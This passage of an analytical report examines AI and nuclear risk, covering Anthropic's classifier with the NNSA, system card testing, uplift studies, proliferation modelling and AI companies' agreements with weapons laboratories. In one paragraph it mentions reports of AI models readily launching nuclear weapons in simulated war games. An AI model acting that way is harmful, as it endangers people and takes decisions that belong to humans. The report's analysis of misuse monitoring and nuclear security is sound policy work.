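The harm done by a false flag depends on what the company does next. If a flag only triggers a second automatic check, even 20,000 false flags may do little harm. If an employee has to spend a minute on each, they would take more than 330 hours. If the company suspended the user's account or called the police, a false-positive rate of 2% would be intolerable. A missed conversation also matters less if other safeguards are likely to stop the user. Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, even though they are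 almost never equally bad.

### What happened with real conversations

By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Anthropic reported that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones, but that the classifier still worked well.

When events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. The test hadn't turned up false positives like these. The test prompts may have included too few questions from people following the news, or the false-positive rate may never have been zero. Harmless conversations change with the news, so a rate that Anthropic measures in a quiet month may not hold during a crisis.

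Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, called hierarchical summarization, which reviews flagged conversations together. One conversation about nuclear weapons may look suspicious by itself, but if many of them are about the same week's news, the users are probably just discussing the news. With this context, the tool correctly identified the conversations as harmless.

Using two tools in this way is a good answer to the problem of false flags, because the classifier can flag conversations broadly and the second tool can clear most of the harmless ones. In the hypothetical case with 20,000 false flags, a second tool that cleared 99% of them would leave 200 for people to read. But if the second tool also clears conversations that really are concerning, the whole system's detection rate falls below the classifier's. Anthropic hasn't reported detection or false-positive rates for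 the two tools combined, and those rates would show how well the system works in practice.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers as potentially harmful. They were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know the classifier was on. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, because the red-teamers weren't writing prompts to suit the classifier. It would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how many of their prompts the classifier missed. The red-teamers were also staff pretending to be misusers, and Anthropic didn't describe any case in which the classifier had caught a real user trying to develop a weapon, though there may not have been any.

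Anthropic was monitoring only "a percentage" of Claude's traffic and didn't give the figure. That share could matter more than anything in the test results, because the 94.8% detection rate applies only to conversations that the classifier examines. If the share were 10%, to take an invented number, the chance of flagging any one concerning conversation would be about 9.5%. Partial coverage is a normal way to try out a new safeguard, and the company may well have extended it since.

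Anthropic describes a tool that monitors and flags, and doesn't mention it stopping Claude's reply. A tool that blocks can keep dangerous information from reaching the user, whereas one that only flags may alert the company after the user has read the answer. An alert is still useful then if the company can close the account, but less useful if one good answer was all the user needed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions both kinds of safeguard, with monitoring for chemical risks in general and classifiers that block the most serious content about chemical weapons.

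### Have other developers adopted it?

An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and hoped that any AI developer could use the partnership as a blueprint.

There seems to be no public report of another developer doing so, though one may have done it privately. Companies often keep quiet about how they look for misuse, because a detailed description would also help the people they are looking for. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes the Forum's programme on the subject, which aims to reach a shared understanding of the threats, tests and safeguards. One danger it cites is that someone could use AI to target a site that processes nuclear or radiological material. The classifier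 was built for a different problem, conversations about developing weapons, so the Forum's members may need other tools as well.

It is also questionable whether other companies could adopt the classifier "easily", as the spokesperson said. The software is probably the simple part. Another company would also need the list of indicators, and the NNSA may want a say in who receives it. The company would have to set its own cut-off, because its users ask different questions from Claude's, and build something like Anthropic's second tool to deal with the false flags. Anthropic wrote of other developers putting similar safeguards in place "in partnership with NNSA", which suggests they would work with the agency rather than just install the software. A company with a large safety team could manage this, but a small company might struggle.

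The classifier can't help developers that publish their models' weights, because users run those models on their own computers, where the developer never sees the conversations.

### Nuclear testing in Anthropic's 2026 system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. The cards report tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections. Nuclear weapons are much less prominent in two of the later 2026 cards than in the February card.

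The Opus 4.6 card of that month still grouped nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The policy had one threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use any of these weapons, and a higher one for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources. The higher threshold resembles Judge Warren's worry in the *Progressive* case that an article might save a medium-sized country some time.

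Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 didn't cross the higher threshold for either biology or nuclear weapons. The card provides trials and expert opinions on biology that readers can examine. Anthropic ran no nuclear weapons tests of its own and relied on the NNSA. It doesn't publish the NNSA's results, so nobody outside the two organisations can check the nuclear part of the conclusion.

The categories had changed by the summer. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists three areas that the company assessed under the policy: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the risk of a model acting against its developers' intentions when the stakes are high. The July card for Opus 5 has a threshold worded almost the same as the earlier one for people with basic technical training, but it mentions only chemical and biological weapons. None of that card's headings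 refers to nuclear or radiological risk.

The lack of a nuclear section doesn't prove that the nuclear tests had stopped. Anthropic never ran the tests itself or published the results, so a card without that section leaves out only a few sentences of description. Those sentences were still useful, because readers learned from them that someone with the right knowledge was testing the models. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that it didn't do dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons. A similar sentence about nuclear weapons would have settled whether the tests had stopped.

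Anthropic still seemed to take the danger seriously. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported in July that the company was hiring analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. The analysts might design tests, or mostly review conversations that the classifiers flag. If they design tests, they will face the same limits on classified information that led Anthropic to turn to the NNSA.

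The partnership may have been in trouble by then. After Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. It isn't clear whether that review covered the testing of Claude or only the department's own use of it. The classifier could keep running without the agency, though nobody at Anthropic could update the indicators with the agency's knowledge. The tests are harder to replace, and if the review ended them, Claude would have had no nuclear testing unless Anthropic or another agency took over.

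## How much could AI add to nuclear danger?

For most people who might want a nuclear weapon, the hardest part is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which chatbots can't supply. This limits how much danger AI can add, but lack of information is a bigger obstacle in some forms of nuclear danger than in others.

### What has held people back

A government that decides to build a nuclear weapon needs nuclear material, the plants to make it, engineers, money, and either secrecy or a willingness to defy other countries, but it doesn't need a secret formula. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this point in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable. The Manhattan Project's scientists understood before their first test that knowledge of the physics would spread and that a country with enough resources could work out the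 complicated parts of the design. International controls therefore focus on the material. Only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable for a weapon's core, so inspectors try to account for all the relevant material in countries without nuclear weapons.

Roughly ten technically advanced countries know how to make the material for a nuclear weapon but haven't built one, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025). These countries have presumably held back for political reasons, so a better chatbot would change little for them. A less advanced country might gain more, because AI could partly make up for a shortage of engineers. But the country would still have to build production plants, which satellites and inspectors look for.

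A terrorist group has no such plants and would have to steal or buy the material. If it succeeded, knowledge would matter more to it than to a state, because it would have few experts. Bajema and Zarka (2025) asked weapons specialists about this in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The specialists expect such groups to rely on publicly available models, which sometimes invent plausible answers that an untrained user can't recognise as wrong. They also said that most such groups stick to methods they know, and that conventional weapons are much easier to get and control. Invented answers will become less of an obstacle as models improve, but groups will still have these reasons to prefer conventional weapons.

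Stealing weapons-usable material means getting past guards, barriers, alarms and a response force. Operators arrange these defenses in independent layers so that a single failure doesn't let a thief through, and they protect the most dangerous material most heavily, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026). They also keep floor plans, transport schedules and security system configurations secret. This secrecy makes theft harder, but the missing information is about a particular site rather than physics, and a thief who obtained it would still have to get past the guards.

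A saboteur has to reach the systems whose failure would release a lot of radiation, but doesn't have to remove anything or build a weapon. Operators protect these systems with the same layers and by disconnecting critical controls from outside networks. Part of the work may be hacking or deceiving staff, which an AI model can help carry out as well as explain. Of the four outcomes, sabotage is probably the one where AI could remove the largest share of the difficulty.

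### The Frontier Model Forum's workshops

The experts at the Forum's 2025 workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation concluded that AI may be an "accelerant" of existing threats more than a source of new ones. They named three abilities that could help attackers: piecing together scattered public information about a site, planning an attack, and deceiving the people who work there. Attackers could do all three before AI, but more slowly. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public about its safety and operations. That openness carried less risk when people had to request each document and read it themselves.

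The Frontier Model Forum studied facilities and materials before weapons design, partly to avoid classified information and partly because it saw an attacker's main difficulty as getting high-quality nuclear material rather than dangerous knowledge. It therefore concluded that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models can do.

That conclusion is convenient for an industry body because it moves much of the work from AI companies to nuclear operators, but nuclear experts argued for it at the workshops, and Panda independently reached a similar view of the material. A more serious weakness is that the workshops left out weapons design, so their finding about existing threats doesn't show whether a model could help someone design a weapon, which is what the NNSA tests Claude for. The three abilities were also possibilities the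 experts discussed rather than results from testing a model, and the Forum called its findings preliminary.

The Forum also found it hard to say which knowledge is dangerous. In biology or chemistry, testers can often point to specific knowledge that a model shouldn't give out. In nuclear security, much of the harmful knowledge is about getting into a guarded building or a protected computer system, and it would apply equally to a dam or a chemical plant. A filter for nuclear subjects might miss a conversation about this kind of break-in.

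### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, began the "Nth country" experiment to find out how easily another country could design a nuclear weapon. The "Nth country" was whichever country got the weapon next. Livermore paid three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons to design an explosive with a "militarily significant yield". The design had to give a small country real influence abroad, even if it built only a few. The physicists could use only unclassified information and had basic computing and technical support.

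The experiment ended on 10 April 1967, after the physicists had spent about three person-years on it. According to a heavily redacted summary that Livermore later released, the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible.

This is strong evidence that trained physicists could produce a plausible design on paper without secret information, even decades before the internet. Zhang and Henderson recount that a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, did something similar with public information in 1976, and that the government classified his work.

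Livermore didn't test whether the physicists could have made a weapon, which would have required them to find the material, make the parts, hide the work from inspectors and avoid fatal accidents. Nobody built the device, so nobody knows for certain that it would have worked. The physicists also had the backing of a national laboratory and much more training than the novices who worry AI developers. Livermore had no second group working under different conditions, so the experiment can't show which kind of help mattered most.

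Later history suggests that design was not the main barrier. Five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by the time the experiment ended, and nine have nuclear weapons today. If the main barrier had been a few person-years of reading, many more countries would probably have them.

An AI model might shorten those three years, or let people with less training do the same work. Either would matter, especially for a small group that couldn't recruit three physicists. But the model would be helping with the part of the job that Livermore had already found manageable.

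### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous practical work comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

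The participants worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Without being taught how, they tried five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

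That measure was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but far fewer did. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that AI gave no help.

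The AI group did slightly better on other measures. In growing cells, the task with the most successes, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The most reasonable reading is that AI helped modestly, with a real chance that it didn't help at all.

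Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone's hands is probably a better way to learn laboratory technique than reading instructions. The models gave wrong answers on one task that required specific materials, and beginners had no easy way to notice the errors. The AI group's opinion of the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

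The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating its result as a worst case. AI may help more when the models are newer or the users have more practice. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, which is some reason for caution about the result, though funders had no authority over the design.

Both studies fit the view that a convincing plan is much easier to produce than a working result, since Livermore's physicists succeeded on paper and most of the Massachusetts novices failed in the laboratory. A nuclear weapon also demands far more practical work than anything in the biology trial. The studies differ in too many ways to compare their success rates directly.

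### Why nobody can run the same trial for nuclear weapons

In biology, the researchers could measure whether people had made a harmless stand-in for the dangerous virus. Nuclear weapons have no such stand-in, so to measure full success in the same way, researchers would have to give beginners weapons-usable material and see whether the device exploded.

Secrecy law would get in the way much earlier. If a participant came up with an accurate design, it could be Restricted Data as soon as she wrote it down. Everyone in the trial would then need a clearance, which would rule out the ordinary beginners the trial was supposed to study. Other scientists couldn't examine the results. A successful trial would also leave a group of people who knew how to design a bomb.

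Even a lawful version of the trial would probably measure the wrong thing. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials because they wanted to test skill. If nuclear researchers did the same, they would remove the main obstacle before the trial began.

Researchers can test parts of the problem. They could ask people to plan an attack on an imaginary facility, with and without an AI model, or measure how well a model helps with ordinary engineering. The Frontier Model Forum wants to develop tests that don't use sensitive information. These would be useful, but someone would have to estimate how a good score on an imaginary site translates into danger at a real one, and there are very few past attacks on which to base that estimate.

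### A model of hiding and finding weapons programmes

Allison and Herzog used a mathematical model, rather than trials, to explore how faster technological progress could affect the risk that a country secretly builds a nuclear weapon. They treat this as a race between technologies that help countries hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. AI could help with both, while 3D printing could help with hiding and satellites with finding.

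They give each side a score. *P* stands for the ability to build and hide a programme, and starts at 20. *D* stands for the ability to detect one, and starts at 50. The two researchers chose these numbers to express the common view that detection is ahead today. The hiders' score then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120:

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

Here *t* is the time in years and *g* is the growth rate. The detectors' score rises in steps, by 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven, because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. The chance of detecting a programme depends on the gap between the scores:

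Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4(*P* − *D*)))

This is almost 100% at today's gap, but it falls to 55% when the sides are level and to about 10% when the hiders are far ahead.

Finally, Allison and Herzog assume a 5% chance each year that some country starts a secret programme, based on a 0.5% chance for each of ten capable countries. As a check, they count two secret programmes that began after 1991 and were discovered by 2024, which is about 6% a year. This count leaves out undiscovered programmes, so the true rate could be higher.

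The scenarios combine three growth rates with ordinary or much larger improvements in detection. Allison and Herzog also ran a version in which countries respond to weak detection by trying more often, up to four times the usual rate. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| How fast hiding technology initially doubles | Ordinary detection | Much better detection | Ordinary detection, countries respond | Much better detection, countries respond |
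|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection almost removes the risk when technology grows slowly, but barely reduces it in the fastest case if countries don't respond. In that case, countries hiding weapons programs are so far ahead that the extra satellites and sensors can't make up the difference. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would need to control the AI models themselves or give countries fewer reasons to want a weapon.

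The 76% figure is the most alarming, and it depends heavily on politics. If countries attempted a programme at the usual rate of 5% a year and 90% of attempts escaped detection from the first day, the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years would be about 36%. The 33% in the fastest case is already close to the most the model allows at that rate. Reaching 76% required assuming that several governments would change their minds about wanting a bomb.

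The ceiling of 120, which represents the limits that physics and the supply of material place on what technology can do, matters even more. Allison and Herzog set it at about twice the level that ordinary detection reaches, so the hiders are ahead after a little over six years even in the slow scenario. If the ceiling were well below the detectors' score, the risk would be close to zero however fast AI improved. Panda and the Forum's experts think material is the main obstacle, which supports a lower ceiling, but nobody has measured where it should be.

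Allison and Herzog also seem to misstate one of their results. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest cases. Under their formula, the share of programmes that escape detection would fall from about 90% to 85%, which cuts the expected number by only around 6%.

The model is intended as a way to structure analysis, not as a forecast, and that is the right way to use it. It shows what someone has to believe to expect a large effect from AI. The most doubtful belief is that a country's ability to build and hide a weapons programme could double every seven months because some measures of AI ability do. A chatbot may get better at answering engineering questions that quickly, but the country still needs years to build a plant.

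Allison and Herzog do answer Montgomery's related objection, from 2025, that countries often struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. They reply that AI is different because businesses and ordinary people already use it, so governments will find skilled users at home. They compare these users to Ukraine's drone racers, who became the core of its military drone operations. The comparison supports their claim that AI skills will be easy to find, but it is less relevant to reactors and enrichment plants because hobbyists don't build them.

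### What the experts at the 2026 roundtable expected

More than 60 people from government, universities, think tanks and companies attended the Federation's roundtable. They didn't agree on whether AI will make the nuclear field safer or more dangerous overall, but they agreed that the risk varies greatly with how AI is used. Many thought that using AI in research was less risky, and that using it to advise leaders in a crisis could be extremely risky.

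They also warned against treating all weapons of mass destruction as interchangeable. Bajema and Zarka make a similar complaint about the attention biological weapons get. The differences between weapons matter here because much of what AI developers know about uplift comes from biology. Biology is closely tied to a fast-moving commercial industry whose tools have many legitimate uses, while nuclear work needs scarce material, large plants and tightly controlled supplies. A large uplift in biology would therefore be weak evidence of a large uplift in nuclear weapons.

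Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in another essay for the roundtable that AI will mostly help countries that already have nuclear weapons. AI can speed up weapon design if it has plenty of data about how weapons perform, and the United States has the most, from its past tests. Russia, Britain and France might benefit too. Long thought AI was otherwise unlikely to change how many countries get nuclear weapons or how far existing arsenals advance. He thought China might be an exception, because it has money and computers but fewer test results, and could advance quickly if it obtained more data or resumed full-scale testing.

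This argument seems right for refining modern warheads but less convincing for a country's first weapon, because Livermore's physicists produced a credible design without secret test data. Allison and Herzog worry more about countries seeking a first weapon, and think AI could replace some of the expert skill they lack. But those countries must first get nuclear material, so the two sides may disagree less about the danger than about what AI can learn.

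### Do the models have dangerous nuclear abilities?

The argument over Anthropic's work with the NNSA became public in October 2025 in Matthew Gault's Wired article, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who had earlier worked on safety at OpenAI, objected that the partnership assumes abilities that nobody has shown the models to have. She doubted that a model would develop them without training on sensitive nuclear data. She argued that if the NNSA tested a model without such training and found nothing alarming, the missing data might be the reason, so the result wouldn't prove that the agency had asked the right questions.

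Her criticism is part of a wider argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI developers compare their technology to nuclear technology while ignoring the nuclear field's strict risk limits. In September 2026 Khlaaf again called for claims about AI danger that evidence could prove or disprove.

The evidence from 2026 supports part of her case. No public test has shown that a model can give someone meaningful help towards a nuclear weapon, and Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below the company's higher nuclear threshold. The biology trial showed that a model can do well on written tests but be much less useful to a beginner than those results suggest.

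But one weakness in Khlaaf's argument about training data is that a model doesn't need secret data to be of some help, since three physicists without access to any produced a credible bomb design in the 1960s. The lack of public evidence is also hard to interpret, because any proof that a model could help would probably be secret. Outsiders can't confirm or reject her objection without the NNSA's findings.

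Anthropic replied in Wired that much of its safety work is building protections against future risks, and that the classifier is an example. It had given a similar reason when it announced the classifier, writing that as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge. This is a reasonable argument for a safeguard that imposes little burden, because a company that waited for proof of a dangerous ability might get it only after a model had given a user the dangerous information.

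The biology trial gives that argument some support, because the pooled estimate leaned towards a benefit and models have since advanced. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits the argument less well, because the company's safety reports began to cover nuclear weapons less. The argument also needs a limit, because a company could use it to justify almost any safeguard by pointing to what a future model might do. The company should therefore say what result would convince it that the safeguard wasn't needed.

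Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Wired that the concerns deserved serious attention, though current models mostly didn't worry him very much. He said nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years, and that this was a reason for prudence.

Stephenson's view holds up best so far, partly because it is the most limited claim. The events of 2026 suggest that hacking may be the part of the danger to watch. Anthropic's Mythos found weaknesses in government systems that weren't nuclear plants, and the most critical plant controls are often offline. Even so, after that result, there is better public evidence that AI has skills that could help a saboteur than that it can design a bomb.

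A weapons laboratory could settle part of the dispute by repeating the Nth Country Experiment with two groups of new physicists, giving one group a frontier model, and having cleared experts compare the designs and the time each group took. The work would have to take place on classified computers, and it would measure only what people can do on paper. The designs would stay secret, but the laboratory could still release a verdict, as Livermore did for the first experiment.

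## What do AI companies' agreements with the weapons laboratories cover?

The weapons laboratories already have a frontier model on classified computers, so they could run an experiment like that. But they got the model for research, and very little in their agreements with AI companies is about whether the models are dangerous.

### OpenAI's agreements

| Date | Agreement or event | Does it study AI risk? | Does it use AI for research? |
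|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Biology evaluation with Los Alamos | Yes | No |
| January 2025 | Reasoning model on the Venado supercomputer | A little, through safety advice | Yes |
| 2025 | Session with more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories | Not directly | Yes |
| December 2025 | Memorandum with the Department of Energy | No | Yes |
| July 2026 | Free and discounted access for Genesis Mission researchers | Possibly, through early access | Yes |

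The biology evaluation is the only one of these whose main purpose was to study risk. Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to have experts carry out and troubleshoot a procedure of standard laboratory tasks, using stand-ins for anything dangerous. The laboratory would measure how much ChatGPT-4o improved their accuracy and the share of tasks they completed. Unlike earlier tests, which used only text, this one would include images and speech, making the model's help more like that of a knowledgeable colleague at the bench.

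The planned test didn't quite match the concern behind it. Los Alamos worried that a model might make biological threats easier for non-experts, but experts need less help with technique and are better at noticing a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the project as a study of how scientists can use AI safely in laboratories. Neither that document nor the company's July 2026 summary gives any results.

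The January 2025 agreement put OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it planned to move the machine to a classified network shared with Livermore and Sandia. Staff across the national laboratories already used OpenAI's models for hundreds of purposes, such as designing materials, but on a classified machine researchers can also give the model secret data. The agreement's only study of risk is the review by OpenAI researchers with security clearances, and neither side seems to have published its findings.

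At the 2025 session, which OpenAI called an "AI Jam", scientists tested how useful the models were on problems from their own fields. They judged the answers and gave OpenAI feedback for future systems. The session could also have revealed risks, for example if a physicist found that a model was surprisingly good at a sensitive problem, but OpenAI's accounts give the number of participants but no scores.

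The December 2025 memorandum sets up a way to share information and discuss later projects. OpenAI made more concrete promises the following summer in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026). It offered $4 million in access to Codex, its coding tool, to about 2,000 Genesis researchers at national laboratories and universities, or roughly $2,000 each. It also committed $3 million to two large research campaigns and offered researchers up to $10 million in model use for $2.5 million.

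One campaign would look for better superconductors. The other would map where AI can already make scientific advances from existing knowledge and computation, and where it still needs new experiments. OpenAI presents the map as a guide for researchers and governments. In a hazardous field, it would come close to a risk assessment, because it would show how far someone could get without a laboratory.

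OpenAI also promised some laboratory leaders early access to new models, so they could prepare "workflows, evaluations, and infrastructure". OpenAI's stated aim is to help the laboratories use the models well, though the evaluations could include tests for danger.

### What the NNSA wants from AI

A week after President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, the NNSA asked AI developers, cloud companies, universities and think tanks for ideas on bringing AI into its work. The NNSA (2025) linked the request to faster nuclear weapons development and better non-proliferation work. The main topics, which did not include testing models for danger, were running AI on classified systems, preparing training data, improving models and organising partnerships.

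The agency also wanted "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering", a phrase that appears in a 2025 law as well. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains this as a repeated cycle of experiments and training rather than software that rewrites itself. A model helps design an experiment or simulation, the laboratory runs it, and the results become training data for the next model. CSIS points out that developers are running short of good training data, so they have a reason to want these partnerships even if the contracts are small.

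The Genesis Mission is mostly civilian science. By November 2026, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it, and companies had committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The mission's director, Darío Gil, said a shortage of money was limiting it. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office.

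The NNSA's part of the programme also includes work on warheads. Brandon Williams, the agency's administrator, wrote in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that the weapons laboratories would use the Genesis computers to improve warhead designs, discover materials and speed up production. The NNSA (2026) also plans two new supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia technology.

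Williams's main example is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that the NNSA (2026) had announced in June as a proof of concept. Engineers gave a commercial frontier model the requirements for the vehicle and its payload, and it produced thousands of initial options. Simulations on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, narrowed these down. The engineers and the model then refined the design in repeated rounds, and people made the final choice. The laboratories 3D-printed the 11-foot body in a single print, with its sections nested inside each other.

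The model was probably made by OpenAI. Williams doesn't name the company, but he writes that an industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos loading the model onto Venado, and OpenAI had agreed to put its models on that machine.

Test vehicles normally cost $1 million to $2 million each, and Williams thinks building them in-house could cut the cost of a flight test by "perhaps" a factor of ten. He runs the agency and was arguing for faster weapons programmes, so someone outside it needs to check his estimate. Aires Tide is also much simpler than a warhead. It carries no nuclear explosive, and if a flight failed, the laboratories would lose a vehicle and some time.

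### Building weapons and deciding to use them

Williams mentions reports of AI models that readily launched nuclear weapons in simulated war games. He responds by distinguishing building warheads with AI from deciding to fire them. He thinks AI can support human decision-makers but never replace them.

Some work falls between building a weapon and deciding to fire it. According to CSIS, researchers at Sandia are developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control. A President with only minutes to decide whether to launch would depend heavily on a program that detects incoming missiles. Williams's rule would allow this work as "support", though it is close to the use that many experts at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable considered extremely risky.

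Design raises a similar difficulty. Williams describes a machine as the vehicle's principal designer, even though people chose the final version. If engineers pick from options that a model generated and another computer filtered, they keep formal control but may never see a better or safer design that the process discarded. This matters little for a test vehicle, but the people who sign off on a warhead design would need to understand why it works, not just choose it from a list.

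### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic's agreements are the closest equivalent to OpenAI's. In July 2025 Anthropic extended access to Claude to all of Livermore, about 10,000 people, and included nuclear deterrence in the research it would support. It later joined the Genesis Mission, through which it hoped to offer the department's researchers Claude and a team of engineers to build tools for them. These agreements cover the use of AI, while Anthropic's study of nuclear risk was with the NNSA itself.

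In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. Claude was still available across Livermore at the time of the order, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

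Relations have since improved. Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* reports that Anthropic's status as a federal contractor became active again on 12 June. A judge sided with the company against the military on 27 August, and a week later Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026) reported that relations were improving. None of these events specifically concerned Livermore, so it remains unclear whether the laboratory's staff kept access to Claude or regained it.

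Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seem to have no public agreement of this kind with a weapons laboratory. Oak Ridge, a national laboratory that isn't one of the three weapons laboratories, uses AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and improves computer code. A scientist there said it cut some work on supercomputer software from months or even years to days, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*.

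Both companies do work for the military. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* covers agreements that opened classified networks to several suppliers, including Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show close ties between the military and all four developers (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). But the Pentagon is responsible for missiles, submarines and bombers, while the NNSA is responsible for the nuclear explosive, so a Pentagon contract is poor evidence that a company's models are used in warhead work.

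### The conflict between using and judging AI

The NNSA judges whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and it also wants good models for its own weapons work. The developer therefore supplies the agency that tests its models. Anthropic was in this position in 2025, when it rolled out Claude at Livermore in July and announced its classifier with the NNSA in August.

If a test shows that a new model reveals too much, reporting this could delay a release that the laboratories are waiting for, or annoy a company whose engineers work in their buildings. That pressure can do damage even if nobody lies, because a tester might ask fewer follow-up questions or call a borderline answer acceptable. Money adds to the pressure, since a programme short of funds will find it hard to turn down model use at a quarter of the price.

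There is no public evidence that the NNSA has softened a finding, but the results are secret, so outsiders probably wouldn't know if it had. The agency has strong reasons to be strict, because it is legally required to protect nuclear secrets and a leak would embarrass it badly. It tests for what the public could learn from a model, while the laboratories run their models on closed computers such as Venado, so a model could fail the test and still be acceptable for use there.

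However, an ability that is useful to the laboratories can also worry the NNSA's testers. Williams argues that nobody can simply tell an AI to design a nuclear weapon and expect something useful, because the laboratories' version has guardrails configured for national security work and only the government sees its outputs on classified machines. These limits on access don't show that the underlying model lacks the ability, and the company may sell a closely related model to everyone else. The testers therefore need to know what the laboratories learn about a model's skill at weapons engineering.

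This supports the usual reply to the conflict, which is that testers learn by using the systems. An engineer who spends months on a real design with a model will discover abilities that a red-teamer with a list of questions could miss. The reply is good but has limits. Engineers notice when a model fails to help them, but they have less reason to ask whether its help would be dangerous if someone else received it. They are also experts, so they may not see how much the model would help a beginner. What they learn helps the testers only if somebody passes it on.

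A dispute over how a model is used can also interrupt safety testing. The February 2026 order arose from a dispute over military uses of Claude, but the department responded by reviewing all of its Anthropic contracts, possibly including those for safety tests. With a separate testing agreement, officials could have stopped buying Claude without raising doubts about whether anyone was still testing its safety.

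Separating the two roles would require a few fairly ordinary rules. The people who test a model shouldn't choose which models the laboratories buy, and their budget shouldn't depend on the company's gifts or discounts. Their findings should reach someone who isn't waiting to use the model. Within the NNSA, the counterterrorism staff who probably run the tests already work separately from the weapons designers, but both groups report to Williams, who is enthusiastic about using AI for weapons.

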